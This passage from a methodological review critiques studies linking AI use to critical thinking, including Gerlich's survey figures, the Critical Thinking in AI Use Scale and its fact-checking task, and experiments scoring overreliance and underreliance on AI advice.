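The two questions in the first pair are nearly the same. This overlap would weaken the negative correlation if Gerlich counted agreement with the cross-checking statement as more AI use, but strengthen it if Gerlich reversed the statement's score. The article does not explain how Gerlich combined the five questions. In the second pair, trusting recommendations is close to the opposite of questioning them, so the two answers would tend to correlate negatively even if AI use had no effect on anyone's thinking.

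### Figures that do not agree

The article gives two different values for each of its main correlations:

| Scores compared | Correlation matrix | Summary table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and cognitive offloading | .89 | .72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −.49 | −.68 |
| Cognitive offloading and critical thinking | −.48 | −.75 |

The correlation of −.49 fits the rest of the article better than −.68 does. Gerlich ran a regression that predicted critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms, and all eight together explained 24.4% of the variation. At a correlation of −.68, AI use alone would explain 46%, and adding predictors cannot lower that share. At −.49, it would explain 24%. If −.49 is right, about 66 of every 100 people in the upper half for AI use would be in the lower half for self-rated critical thinking.

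The −.49 reported for "critical thinking" may come from only one question rather than all eight. The text gives −.494 as the correlation between AI use and answers to a single question about evaluating sources.

Gerlich also used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a score into differences between groups and differences within them. One table is supposed to relate AI use to critical thinking scores, but it covers education, gender, occupation and age, with no row for AI use. Another table covers a different outcome, a single question about how often people do activities that need deep concentration. This second table was originally published as a copy of the first. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), published in September, replaced it and stated that the conclusions were unaffected.

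The replacement solves only part of the problem, because both tables still give the same figures, apart from rounding, for education (1,053.71) and for the variation left over (164.87). Two different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical values. The total variation in the concentration question, calculated from the answers that Gerlich lists, is about 1,264, and the new analyses of age and occupation add up to almost exactly that. The repeated figures therefore probably belong to the concentration question, which would mean that the article's table of critical thinking scores is not based on those scores.

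The education figures also look wrong for the concentration question. They imply that education explains about 86% of the variation in people's answers. Gerlich also compared the same groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses only the order of the answers. Its result implies that education explains about 2% of the variation in rank (*H* / 665 = 14.26 / 665 = 0.021). Using ranks could change the result somewhat, but not from 86% to 2%.

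The negative correlation may still be real, but these errors make its exact size unreliable until someone reanalyses the data, which Gerlich offers to share on reasonable request.

Gerlich names two limitations, reliance on self-report and possible bias in the sample. The sample was unusual, since 323 of the 666 participants (48%) said they had a doctorate. Gerlich also recommends experiments that vary how much people use AI, which would better show whether AI use affects their thinking.

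### How ratings became test results

The wording of Gerlich's article makes it easy to mistake the ratings for test results. In the discussion, Gerlich describes the critical thinking scores "as measured by comprehensive assessments like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment", and elsewhere writes that heavier users had lower scores on "critical thinking assessments". Only the questionnaire in the appendix makes clear that participants did not take a test.

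The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* repeated the mistake more explicitly. It said that the more people use AI tools, "the worse they perform on critical thinking tests", and that Gerlich had used the Halpern assessment to measure their abilities. It warned that the data on AI use were self-reported, but contrasted them with critical thinking scores that "came from standardized tests".

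In Gerlich's data, frequent users gave themselves lower ratings. They may reason less well, or they may be more willing to admit that they do not check things. Lower scores on a test would be evidence that they reason less well, although not that AI was the cause.

### Why answers on the same form agree

When the same people rate both their AI use and their thinking, shared method variance may produce some of the correlation. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated qualities, but the wish to look good accounts for 20% of the variation in each. That wish then correlates with each score at √.20, or about .45, so the two scores correlate at .45 × .45 = .20 even though the qualities are unrelated.

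The correlation can also be negative. If people think that relying on AI looks bad and checking sources looks good, those who want to look good will report relying on AI less and checking sources more. In this example, the correlation would be −.20.

Gerlich's questionnaire may have encouraged this. If participants saw the questions in the order of the appendix, they were asked about "critical thinking outside of AI tools" before they rated either their AI use or their thinking. That wording implies that using AI and thinking critically are opposites. A participant who accepts this and considers herself a careful thinker may then understate her AI use to be consistent.

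However, shared method variance is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. To produce −.49 by itself, the wish to look good would have to account for 49% of the variation in each score. A tendency to agree with everything would raise both scores, which would make the correlation more positive. Education does not explain much either. It correlated at −.34 with AI use and .34 with critical thinking, and controlling for it only weakens the correlation from −.49 to about −.42. The rest could come from overlapping questions, age, or a real difference in how people think.

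Two self-ratings do not always correlate strongly. In the study of the shorter Vietnamese scale, critical thinking explained only about 7% of the variation in 189 students' confidence in using AI, a correlation of about .26. Researchers have to examine in each study whether shared method variance explains the results, but that possibility does not automatically make every result worthless.

The reliance questionnaire by Hou, Zhu and Sudarshan, used in their 2025 study of 808 students, has the same problem. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bari, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger critical thinking was associated with more reflective and cautious use of AI in that study, while trust without enough evaluation was associated with thoughtless use. This is consistent with critical thinking protecting people from overreliance, but a student who describes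 herself as a careful thinker will probably also describe her use of AI as careful, however she actually used it.

In a later experiment, Hou, Zhu and colleagues gave some of 226 students a critical thinking programme that included structured dialogue and AI-supported mentoring, and compared them with students who did the same kind of project without it. They collected chat histories and group reports as well as questionnaires. The programme did not significantly raise self-reported critical thinking, so a researcher with only that questionnaire would have concluded that it had failed. But students who took part used AI less thoughtlessly, adopted less of its content and produced more creative solutions.

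### A survey that added scored questions

Bari and colleagues avoided shared method variance by adding a short test to their survey. They interviewed 22 people, mostly students, about their use of AI and then gave them seven reasoning problems with right and wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Participants solved an average of 4.78 problems, or 68%.

People who agreed more strongly that "AI has reduced my patience to struggle with problems" solved fewer of them (*r* = −.36). This kind of result is more informative than a correlation between two self-ratings, but a sample of 22 people is far too small to establish it. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −.68 to .07. Estimating a correlation of this size to within .10 would take about 290 people.

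The researchers also sorted the 22 participants into three types of AI user and ranked their answers by how well they predicted test scores. They describe both analyses as exploratory, and with so few people in each group, another 22 participants might well produce different types. Two participants did not report working without AI on the reasoning problems, so some test scores may not reflect unaided thinking.

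A larger study with the same design would show whether people who report a loss of patience also reason less well, which neither Gerlich's survey nor the Vietnamese studies can show. It would still leave the direction of cause open. AI use may reduce people's patience and make them worse at reasoning problems, or people who find the problems hard may turn to AI sooner and then blame it for their impatience.

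### What only the respondent can report

Self-report is easier to defend when researchers want to know about people's experience. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who uses an AI's answer unchanged may have read it carefully and decided that it was good enough. Neither her finished document nor a record of her edits would distinguish her from someone who never read the answer, but she could tell a researcher whether she had read it.

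Effort is partly how hard a task feels, which people can report in a survey. A scored test can show whether a nurse finds the mistakes in an AI-written leaflet for patients with diabetes, but not whether finding them felt harder than writing the leaflet herself. That matters to a hospital deciding whether to use AI for such work, because staff who find checking exhausting may stop doing it. Lee and colleagues' survey also covered hundreds of real tasks in many occupations, whereas an experiment usually gives everyone the same few tasks.

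Asking people also helps explain why they do not check AI's answers. Of the 319 workers, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on AI, 55 considered the task trivial, 58 found the AI's answers hard to check, often because they did not know the subject well enough, and 44 lacked time. These explanations may be incomplete, since people do not always know why they do things, but they suggest different remedies. One sales representative said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job", which left little time to think about what the AI had written. A course in critical thinking would not give her more time, and she might already do well on any test of it.

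## A questionnaire about AI use tested against fact-checking

Bari and colleagues' survey with scored problems had only 22 participants, while the studies in *Understanding critical thinking in generative artificial intelligence use* had far more. In the first of six studies, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) wrote a 13-statement questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, and in the other five they gave versions of it to 1,341 people. In two of those five, participants also answered questions with right and wrong answers. Scores on the scale did not predict how well people solved reasoning puzzles, but they modestly predicted how well people judged whether statements shown by a chatbot were true or false.

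### From ninety statements to thirteen

The team began with 90 statements, 18 for each of five qualities: verification, scepticism, openness, motivation to understand AI, and reflection on its ethical and social effects. They adapted most of the statements from Sosu's scale, the Critical Thinking Toolkit from Derby, and the Critical Thinking Motivational Scale.

Sosu's statement about sources changed twice. The original is "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgments". In the first AI version, respondents say they tend "to check the sources of AI-generated information before fully relying on it". The final version is "I often look at the sources of AI content before I rely on it". Each version describes a less thorough check than the one before. Someone who only glances at a website's name under an AI answer can truthfully agree with the last one.

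Other statements no longer resemble the originals. For example, "I often re-evaluate my experiences so that I can learn from them" became a statement about staying sceptical of AI-generated information.

Three senior members of the team cut the 90 statements to 30. Students and recent graduates in Singapore then sorted these into the five qualities, and the team revised the statements that people misplaced. The fourth and last round had five judges, and at least four had to place a statement correctly to meet the 72% threshold. Three statements failed, leaving 27.

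Next, 270 American adults rated the 27 statements, and a factor analysis produced three usable factors: verification, motivation and reflection. Scepticism and openness did not form factors of their own. The statements the team dropped included one about wondering whether AI responses are biased and one about looking at things in more than one way, although most definitions of critical thinking would include both.

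Of the 13 remaining statements, five are about verification, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". Four are about motivation, such as "I try to understand why AI gives different answers". The four reflection statements are about AI's effects on the environment and society, its ethical problems, and who benefits or gets hurt, not about rethinking one's own answer.

The total score is the average of the three subscale scores, so checking counts for only a third of it, and someone who seldom checks can outscore someone who always does. A pharmacist who checks everything an AI assistant tells her (5 out of 5) but has no interest in how it works or how it affects society (1 and 1) would score 2.3. A colleague who seldom checks (2) but is fascinated by both subjects (5 and 5) would score 4.0.

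As in the Georgia inventory, all the statements describe the respondent favourably. Five also contain the word "sometimes". Someone who has checked an AI answer against other sources only twice can agree that she sometimes does this, while someone who always does it may be unsure whether to agree.

The three factors held up in two new samples of 376 and 290 American adults. In the first sample, they correlated with one another at .45 to .49, so they are much more distinct than the factors in Cong-Lem's first scale.

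### How the scale relates to other questionnaires

The same two samples filled in several other questionnaires:

| Compared with | Correlation with the scale | People |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking disposition (Sosu's scale) | .70 | 376 |
| Need for cognition | .36 | 376 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .20 | 376 |
| Frequency of AI use | .26 | 290 |
| Dependence on AI | −.01 and .19 | 376 and 290 |
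| Social desirability | .01 | 290 |

The correlation of .70 is partly due to similarities between the questionnaires. The team adapted many of its statements from Sosu's, and on both questionnaires people are asked whether they agree with favourable descriptions of themselves. The correlation is also with the underlying factor, from which the statistical model has removed some random error. Total scores would correlate somewhat less strongly.

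The new scale's correlation of .20 with actively open-minded thinking is less encouraging. The two measures share only 4% of their variation, and the actively open-minded thinking questionnaire has the best record of predicting performance among those in earlier sections.

To measure social desirability, Lau and colleagues asked people whether statements such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone" were true of them. People who claimed such unlikely virtues scored no higher on the AI scale, and with 290 participants the true correlation was probably between −.11 and .13. This is good evidence that the scores did not come from a wish to look virtuous. But the participants were paid volunteers in an online study and had no reason to impress anyone, whereas applicants for a job that involves AI would.

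Frequent users of AI scored higher on this scale (.26), whereas in Gerlich's survey they scored lower on self-rated critical thinking (−.49). Lau and colleagues left out people who never use AI and asked about habits that frequent users have more chances to practise. Gerlich asked partly about trust in AI and about thinking without it. Whether AI users score well or badly on surveys of critical thinking may depend largely on these differences in wording and sample.

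Two further groups answered the scale twice. Among 92 students in Singapore, scores a week apart correlated at .70, and among 122 other people, scores two weeks apart correlated at .65. Because the groups were different and the two figures are close, the lower one does not show that answers drift with time. At .65, about 72 of every 100 people in the upper half would still be there two weeks later and 28 would have moved to the lower half, although few people change how they check things in that time. Lau and colleagues suggest that the scale might help identify people who need support in using AI critically, but they note that nobody has yet established how well it predicts anything in such settings. Because scores change this much between occasions, a single score is an unreliable basis for decisions about individuals.

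### Two performance results

The 376 participants also took a four-problem version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. One problem reads, "A farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died. How many are left?" The answer is 8, and 84% got it right. Another asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, because a hole is empty, but only 35% got it right. The researchers expected people with higher scores on the scale to do better.

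In the last study, 191 adults judged statements from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They clicked a button to request each statement, then marked it correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers had fixed the 12 statements beforehand, and half were false. One false statement was that George Mallory reached the top of Everest in 1922, and one true statement was that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989. For half of the true and half of the false statements, the chatbot gave a working link to a relevant page. For the rest, the link was broken, led to an irrelevant page or was missing. The computer assigned the kinds of link at random, so hard statements weren't consistently paired with bad links.

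| | Cognitive Reflection Test | Fact-checking task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 376 | 191 |
| Questions | 4 | 12 |
| Difference in score per point on the scale | −0.16 problems | +6.91 percentage points |
| Variation explained (*R*²) | 1% | 6% |
| Correlation | −.09 | .25 |
| Plausible range for the true correlation | −.19 to .01 | .11 to .38 |
| Of 100 people in the upper half on the scale, number in the upper half on the task | 47 | 58 |

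The correlations follow from the published regression results. A person who scored one point higher on the five-point scale correctly judged, on average, an additional 6.91% of the 12 statements, or 0.83 of a statement. Someone who strongly agreed with every item would correctly judge only about 1.7 more statements than someone who answered "neither agree nor disagree" throughout.

This is a small advantage, but a correlation of .25 is respectable for a questionnaire. It equals the correlation between actively open-minded thinking and how often people looked again in Haran and colleagues' first experiment, and is slightly above the .20 for the California instruments among new nursing students. The result for accuracy (*p* of about .0004) is also unlikely to be a fluke of running many analyses, because it would remain significant after a correction for all 32 regressions that Lau and colleagues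 report for this study.

The five verification statements alone predicted fact-checking at least as well as the whole scale, with a correlation of .28. The correlation was .19 for motivation and .13 for reflection, the latter not statistically significant. A researcher who only wants to predict fact-checking could therefore leave out the other eight statements.

The difference between the two results is also too large to be due to chance. It must come from the tasks or from the samples, since different people took part.

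### Was the reflection test a poor match?

Lau and colleagues blame the Cognitive Reflection Test. They argue that its scores mostly depend on intelligence, skill with numbers and working memory, and that many online participants have seen the problems before (40 to 50% or more, according to estimates they cite). In their own sample, 83% solved at least two of the four problems.

The point about numbers is weak for this version of the test, because the sheep problem needs no arithmetic and anyone who multiplies the dimensions of the hole is already making a mistake. People get these problems wrong when they answer before understanding the question, which a critical thinker should be good at avoiding.

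Familiarity may well have obscured differences between people, but it would not obviously turn a positive correlation into a slightly negative one. Most participants also missed the problem about the hole, so they had not simply memorised the answers. The shortness of the test cannot explain the result either. If the test's reliability were only .50 and the true correlation were .20, the expected correlation, given the scale's reliability of .88, would be .20 × √(.88 × .50), or about .13. The data make a correlation above .01 implausible.

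The scale's wording is a better argument for a mismatch. Its items cover things like checking sources and worrying about AI's electricity use, which don't help anyone solve a sheep puzzle. On this view, the scale measures what people do with AI output and was unlikely to predict performance on anything else. The researchers predicted that the reflection subscale in particular would go with higher scores, but this prediction rested more on the shared word "reflection" than on shared content.

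They reached this explanation after their prediction had failed, but they rightly went on to test it with a task closer to the scale. The scale predicted performance on that task, which supports their explanation. The support would be stronger if the 191 participants had also taken the reflection test, because a scale that predicted one but not the other in the same people would leave little room for other explanations. If the explanation is right, high scores on the scale aren't evidence of better critical thinking in general. The Derby questionnaire, which doesn't mention AI, also failed to predict scores on a reflection test, so the problem may not be specific to this scale.

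### What "unsure" does to the score

In the fact-checking task, "unsure" counted as wrong. Suppose two people each know the answers to the same number of statements, six of the 12. One marks the other six as unsure and scores 50%. The other tosses a coin for each, gets three right on average and scores 75%. This 25-point difference reflects only a willingness to guess, and it is more than three times the advantage associated with a one-point increase on the scale. Including equal numbers of true and false statements stops people from beating chance by marking everything correct, but they still score higher that way (50%) than by marking everything unsure (0%).

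So high scorers on the scale may have judged the statements better, or they may just have been readier to choose. The supplement to the article goes some way towards separating the two. For the six statements with a working, relevant link, it reports how both right answers and "unsure" answers varied with scores on the scale. Right, unsure and wrong answers must add up to 100%, so the change in wrong answers follows by subtraction:

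| Change per point, in percentage points | Right | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | +3.51 | −3.48 | −0.03 |
| Verification | +4.69 | −2.35 | −2.34 |
| Motivation | +0.89 | −1.88 | +0.99 |
| Reflection | +1.41 | −2.23 | +0.82 |

On these statements, people with higher total scores gave more right answers and fewer "unsure" ones, but practically the same number of wrong ones. If they had simply guessed instead of answering "unsure", half of the extra answers would be wrong, so right and wrong answers would each rise by about 1.74 points. The estimated increase in right answers was 3.51 points, with a standard error of 2.25, so the data are consistent with an increase of 1.74 or with none. The results for the verification subscale were better, because people who said they check AI content gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer unsure ones, as real checking should produce.

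About three quarters of the scale's overall advantage came from the other six statements, which had no usable link. Right answers to these rose by 10.32 percentage points for each additional point on the scale. Lau and colleagues write that high scorers were less likely to choose "unsure" in this situation, but their measure counts only right answers, so it would rise just as much if people made fewer mistakes. The supplement gives no separate figures for unsure and wrong answers, so readers cannot use it to check this explanation.

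Assuming half of all guesses are right, guessing alone would explain the 10.32 points only if "unsure" answers fell by about 21 percentage points per point on the scale, roughly six times the drop on the statements with good links. A mixture of better judgement and greater willingness to commit to an answer seems more likely than either alone, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

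The scoring also penalises some good thinking. The instructions told participants that they did not need search engines or other AI tools. A participant who followed them, found a broken link and concluded that she couldn't tell whether the statement was true would have scored nothing, even though her response was sensible. Baron's scale, by contrast, gives credit for agreeing that there is nothing wrong with being undecided. Participants who checked strictly could also lose points, because the answer key says it is true that the Stockton and Darlington was the first public railway, but horse-drawn public railways such as the Surrey Iron Railway had opened earlier. These flaws could have hidden part of a real advantage as easily as created a false one.

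Lau and colleagues offer their data on request, so someone could settle much of this by counting each participant's wrong answers. A new study could ask participants for the probability that each statement is true and score their answers with the Brier rule. Under that rule, the average penalty is 1 for guessing with full certainty, compared with 0.5 for answering 50%.

### Judging well and reporting that one checked

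The study had five main outcomes, but only two of them came from anything other than participants' descriptions of themselves:

| Outcome | Source of the score | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 12 statements | Answer key | .25 |
| Depth of a short essay about AI | Marking by GPT-4o | .18 |
| How many statements they had verified | Participant | .15 |
| Number of ways they had verified them | Participant | .18 |
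| Depth of their own essay | Participant | .29 |

For the essay, participants wrote for five minutes about how AI might affect themselves, other people and society. GPT-4o scored the essays from 0 to 4, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed with it fairly well (.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). But two models can share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't show that human markers would agree with them. The marking scheme also rewarded essays that named concerns such as bias, privacy or the environment. The reflection statements were also about whether people think about ethics and the environment, so the essay partly measured whether participants would write down what they had in mind when they responded to those statements.

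The scale was more closely related to people's ratings of their own essays (.29) than to the marks the essays received (.18). Shared method variance would produce this pattern, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers asked people how they had checked the statements, and the answers ranged from "I did not verify any statements" to "I verified all statements". Lau and colleagues interpret the results for statements without usable links as a sign that high scorers looked for evidence outside the chatbot. This is possible, but nobody observed them doing it, and the results don't include logs of clicks or searches.

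Checking seems to explain only part of why high scorers were more accurate. If it were the only reason, the correlation between the scale and accuracy would equal the correlation between the scale and checking, which was .15, multiplied by the correlation between checking and accuracy. The latter cannot exceed 1, so checking could account for a correlation of at most .15, but the observed correlation was .25. This limit may be too low, because checking was measured with one vague question, which may be a poor measure. Otherwise, something else helped high scorers, such as knowing more to begin with. Someone who had read about Everest, for example, could know without checking that Mallory died there in 1924 and that Hillary and Tenzing made the first confirmed ascent in 1953. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure prior knowledge, and their regressions do not control for education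 or intelligence.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the order of events. According to the method section, participants judged the statements, reported how much they had checked, wrote the essay, and then filled in the 13-item scale. The discussion gives the opposite order and uses it to argue that the task could not have influenced answers to the scale. If the method section is right, those answers would partly reflect what participants had done in the previous quarter of an hour. Someone who had just opened six links, for example, had more reason to agree that she often checks AI content than someone who had opened none. The chatbot never told participants whether they were right, so success itself could not have changed their answers, but they knew how much they had checked. Asking people to fill in the scale a week or two before the task would remove this doubt.

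### Independent evidence

Verí's (2026) review of questionnaires and tests for AI users, *Beyond AI Literacy*, singles out this scale because its developers compared it with people's judgements about specific claims. Verí slightly overstates the evidence by describing the task as measuring "actual fact-checking behavior", because it recorded people's verdicts, while their checking was self-reported.

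The same review shows that even a correlation of .25 is unusual in this field. Verí pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy (their knowledge of AI and skill in using it) and took a test of it. The average correlation was .055, with a plausible range from −.05 to .16. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reports a correlation inconsistent with its significance level, so the exact figure is uncertain. Lau and colleagues' scale may correlate more strongly with performance because most of its statements are about what people do or think about, whereas people rate their ability on AI literacy questionnaires. But the studies used different tests and participants, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation.

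Verí searched for work published up to August 2026 and reports no replication of the fact-checking result by another team, but does not claim the review is complete. Other researchers have developed their own questionnaires. Ranieri and colleagues tested a 24-item questionnaire on 314 student teachers, and Verí notes that it has not been compared with observed checking. Cong-Lem and co-authors found four factors in a factor analysis of their eight-statement scale. Neither team tested whether Lau and colleagues' scale predicts accuracy.

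The result therefore comes from one team's study of 191 people, using one set of 12 statements. Half of those statements were false, so suspicion was more useful than it would be with a chatbot that is nearly always right. A replication could draw its statements from work that people do with AI, make a smaller share of them false, and record which pages participants open. Until then, employers who need to know how well their staff check AI output have good reason to follow Verí's advice and add a short verification task to the questionnaire.

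## Experiments that record what people do with AI advice

In the chatbot fact-checking task, Lau and colleagues recorded people's verdicts but relied on participants' own reports of how much they had checked. Other researchers have recorded more of the process, such as what people answered before seeing an AI's advice, whether they asked for it and how long they spent on it. Some also gave participants questionnaires, so their results show how well people's descriptions of their decisions match what they did.

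### How researchers score reliance on AI

In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their original answer. The researchers know the correct answers and include questions the AI gets wrong, so that following its advice is sometimes a mistake.

The opposite error to overreliance is underreliance, or rejecting advice that is right. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, measure them like this:

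overreliance = final answers that match wrong advice / all cases of wrong advice

underreliance = final answers that differ from right advice / all cases of right advice

Suppose three people answer ten true-or-false questions, and the AI is right on six and wrong on four:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right (of 6) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong (of 4) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
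| Agreement with the AI | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Correct answers (of 10) | 10 | 6 | 2 |

All three agreed with the AI equally often, but Anna got everything right and Carla got eight answers wrong. If *a* is the share of questions on which the AI is right, then:

agreement = *a* × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − *a*) × overreliance

Many combinations of overreliance and underreliance produce the same agreement, so a researcher who reports only agreement has measured neither.

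Agreement with an AI can also be coincidental. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave the same answer as an AI on 67% of statements for which they had not looked at its answer. Researchers therefore ask people for a first answer, then count how often those who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. The overreliance formula does not correct for coincidental agreement, so it counts people as having relied on the AI even when they already believed the same wrong answer.

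Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can itself change how they behave. Mei and colleagues note that it is a known way to reduce overreliance. Someone who reads the AI's answer first at work may therefore rely on it more than she did in the experiment.

Researchers also need to record whether people move toward or away from the AI's advice. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) asked 549 professionals in the UK to allocate a budget, gave them input from an AI, and let them revise the allocation. About 28% revised it. This figure includes people who moved away from the AI's recommendation, so, as Xavier and colleagues point out, it measures reconsideration rather than acceptance of advice.

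Neither self-rated mindfulness nor confidence in one's own creativity predicted revision alone, but a combination of the two did (*p* = .034). The analysis needs checking because the first model's deviance, a measure of how badly it fits, is 861.76, while a model that gave each of 549 yes-or-no outcomes a 50% chance would have a deviance of only 761. The published figure would make sense for a model with three outcomes (a larger allocation, a smaller one or no change), but the article describes a different model.

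### Who asks an AI about food

Mei and colleagues tested whether people's descriptions of how they make decisions predict how they use AI. They asked 810 volunteers, aged 12 to 90, to imagine preparing a pamphlet for a children's health organisation and to judge ten statements about food, such as the myth that "Pregnant women should be eating for two". For each statement, participants could answer immediately or click to see an AI's verdict, and then click again for its explanation. The researchers had prepared the verdicts and explanations with ChatGPT and made sure that four of the ten verdicts were wrong. They warned participants that the AI might make mistakes.

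The volunteers also filled in three parts of the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire. One covers vigilance, which means careful searching and weighing ("I consider how best to carry out the decision"). Another covers buckpassing, which means leaving decisions to others ("I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me"). Both are scored from 0 to 12. The third, which covers deciding in a hurried and anxious way, predicted none of the outcomes.

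| Outcome | How it was recorded | Each extra point for vigilance | Each extra point for buckpassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the AI's verdict | Clicks | No reliable difference | Odds 6% higher |
| Time spent after opening an explanation | Timer | 0.53 seconds longer | 0.40 seconds shorter |
| Reliance on the AI during the task | Participant's rating from 1 to 5 | No reliable difference | Odds 9% higher |

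The differences in logged behaviour are small. People with high buckpassing scores (more than one standard deviation above average) looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. The three questionnaire scores together explained 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked. When the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the effect of buckpassing was no longer quite significant (*p* = .06).

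People spent an average of 14.3 seconds on a statement after opening the explanation. Those one standard deviation above average in vigilance spent about 1.2 seconds longer, and those one standard deviation above average in buckpassing spent about 1.2 seconds less. The timer ran until the person answered, so the times include thinking, hesitating and any interruptions as well as reading.

The experiment measured reported reliance with a single question at the end. Of the people with high buckpassing scores, 20% said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of those with low scores. Because people described themselves both times, shared method variance could explain this difference, but not why buckpassers also clicked more. Vigilant people spent longer on the explanations but did not report relying on the AI any less, so asking only about reliance would have suggested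 that vigilance made no difference.

Logs of what people click can also be misleading. After revealing the AI's verdict, participants could click a button labelled "Use the AI decision". Hardly anyone did. Participants chose "fact" or "myth" themselves instead, and their answers matched the AI's on 83% of the statements for which they had seen its verdict. Mei and colleagues suspect that the layout was confusing or that people wanted to feel they had made the final decision. Someone who counted only clicks on that button would have concluded that almost nobody relied on the AI.

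When the AI was wrong, people who had looked at its verdict were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had not looked. When the AI was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. The 34-point gap when the AI was wrong could reflect overreliance or the fact that people chose when to look. They probably looked when they were unsure, and they would have made more mistakes on those statements anyway. Without people's answers from before they looked, the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

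In the study by Mei and colleagues, people with high buckpassing scores judged 68% of statements correctly, and people with low scores judged 71% correctly. When both groups had seen wrong verdicts, their accuracy did not differ significantly. These results do not establish the claim in the paper's introduction that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI.

### Estimating one's own score after using AI

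People who finish a task with AI often have to decide whether the result is good enough to use. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they judge their performance. In the first of two studies, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated how well they had done. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, which gave participants a reason not to inflate them.

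The participants scored about three points higher than a norm population, but they overestimated how well they had done. The overestimate is better supported than the gain because it comes from comparing participants' estimates with their own scores, while the gain depends on how similar they were to the norm population. According to HIIT's account, half of the participants worked without AI, but in the first study everyone used it.

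The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, largely disappeared. This could happen even if AI didn't change anyone's insight into their own ability. For example, if an AI supplied most of the answers, so that everyone scored about 13, and everyone guessed 17, strong and weak reasoners would both overestimate themselves by about four points.

The Neuroscience News headline *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* overstates these results. In a true reversal, the best performers would overestimate themselves most. HIIT uses "reversal" to mean that people who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident. But people who rate themselves generously will tend to overstate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores, which could produce this result even if knowing about AI has no effect on confidence. This possibility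 is worth taking seriously because self-rated AI literacy had almost no correlation with tested AI literacy in the studies pooled in Verí's review. Researchers would have to test people's knowledge of AI to find out whether it makes them overconfident.

Nobody appears to have repeated the self-estimates with a newer model. The closest experiment is in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which 80 people each solved ten law school admission problems with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with correct advice and how often they recovered from wrong advice, but these measures do not show whether participants knew how well they had done. A replication could easily give a different result. If a newer model gets 19 of the 20 problems right, and people who follow its advice guess that they got 17, they will underestimate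 their scores without having become any better at judging them.

### An AI that questions people's reasons

Tian and colleagues tested a system designed to make people think critically about their own reasoning. They analysed results from 402 people who judged whether 20 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw eight facts about each house, such as its living area and kitchen quality.

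The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three had help with ten of the houses:

- The recommendation group saw the AI's predicted price category, its confidence and the facts that had influenced it most.
- The evidence group saw evidence for and against each category, but no prediction.
- The critique group had a guided conversation about their own reasons, also without seeing a prediction.

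A participant in the critique group might say that a house sold for a high price because of its living area and good condition, and that she is 76% sure. The program calculates the probability of a high price from those two facts alone, averaging over possible values of the other six. Suppose this probability is 67%, and rises to 78% when the program also includes the house's three bedrooms. A change of more than four percentage points counts as important, so the program asks her how considering the bedrooms would change her confidence. It tells her about the 11-point rise only after she answers. It also asks similar questions about facts that may not support her answer, and presents the strongest case for a different price.

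The critique group relied on the AI less than the recommendation group:

| | Recommendation group | Critique group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 77% | 68% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 41% | 24% |
| Overreliance | 67% | 54% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 28% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but not all are improvements. The AI was wrong about two of the ten houses, so the drop in overreliance means each person matched about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions on average. It was right about the other eight, so the rise in underreliance means each person rejected about 0.63 more correct ones. At these rates, the critique would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 62% of the time, even if people replaced every wrong prediction they rejected with the right answer. The critique group was not significantly more accurate than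 any other group.

Calling this a reduction in "overreliance" is also questionable, because Tian and colleagues compared the critique group's answers with AI predictions that the group never saw. People cannot follow a prediction they have not seen, although the program's questions may lead them towards it. Hiding the predictions is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, since the evidence group did not see them either and still switched to the AI's answer in 39% of cases. A useful baseline would be how often people working alone happened to give the AI's wrong answers, but Tian and colleagues left that group out of their comparison of reliance.

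### Whether the house-price questionnaires agreed with behaviour

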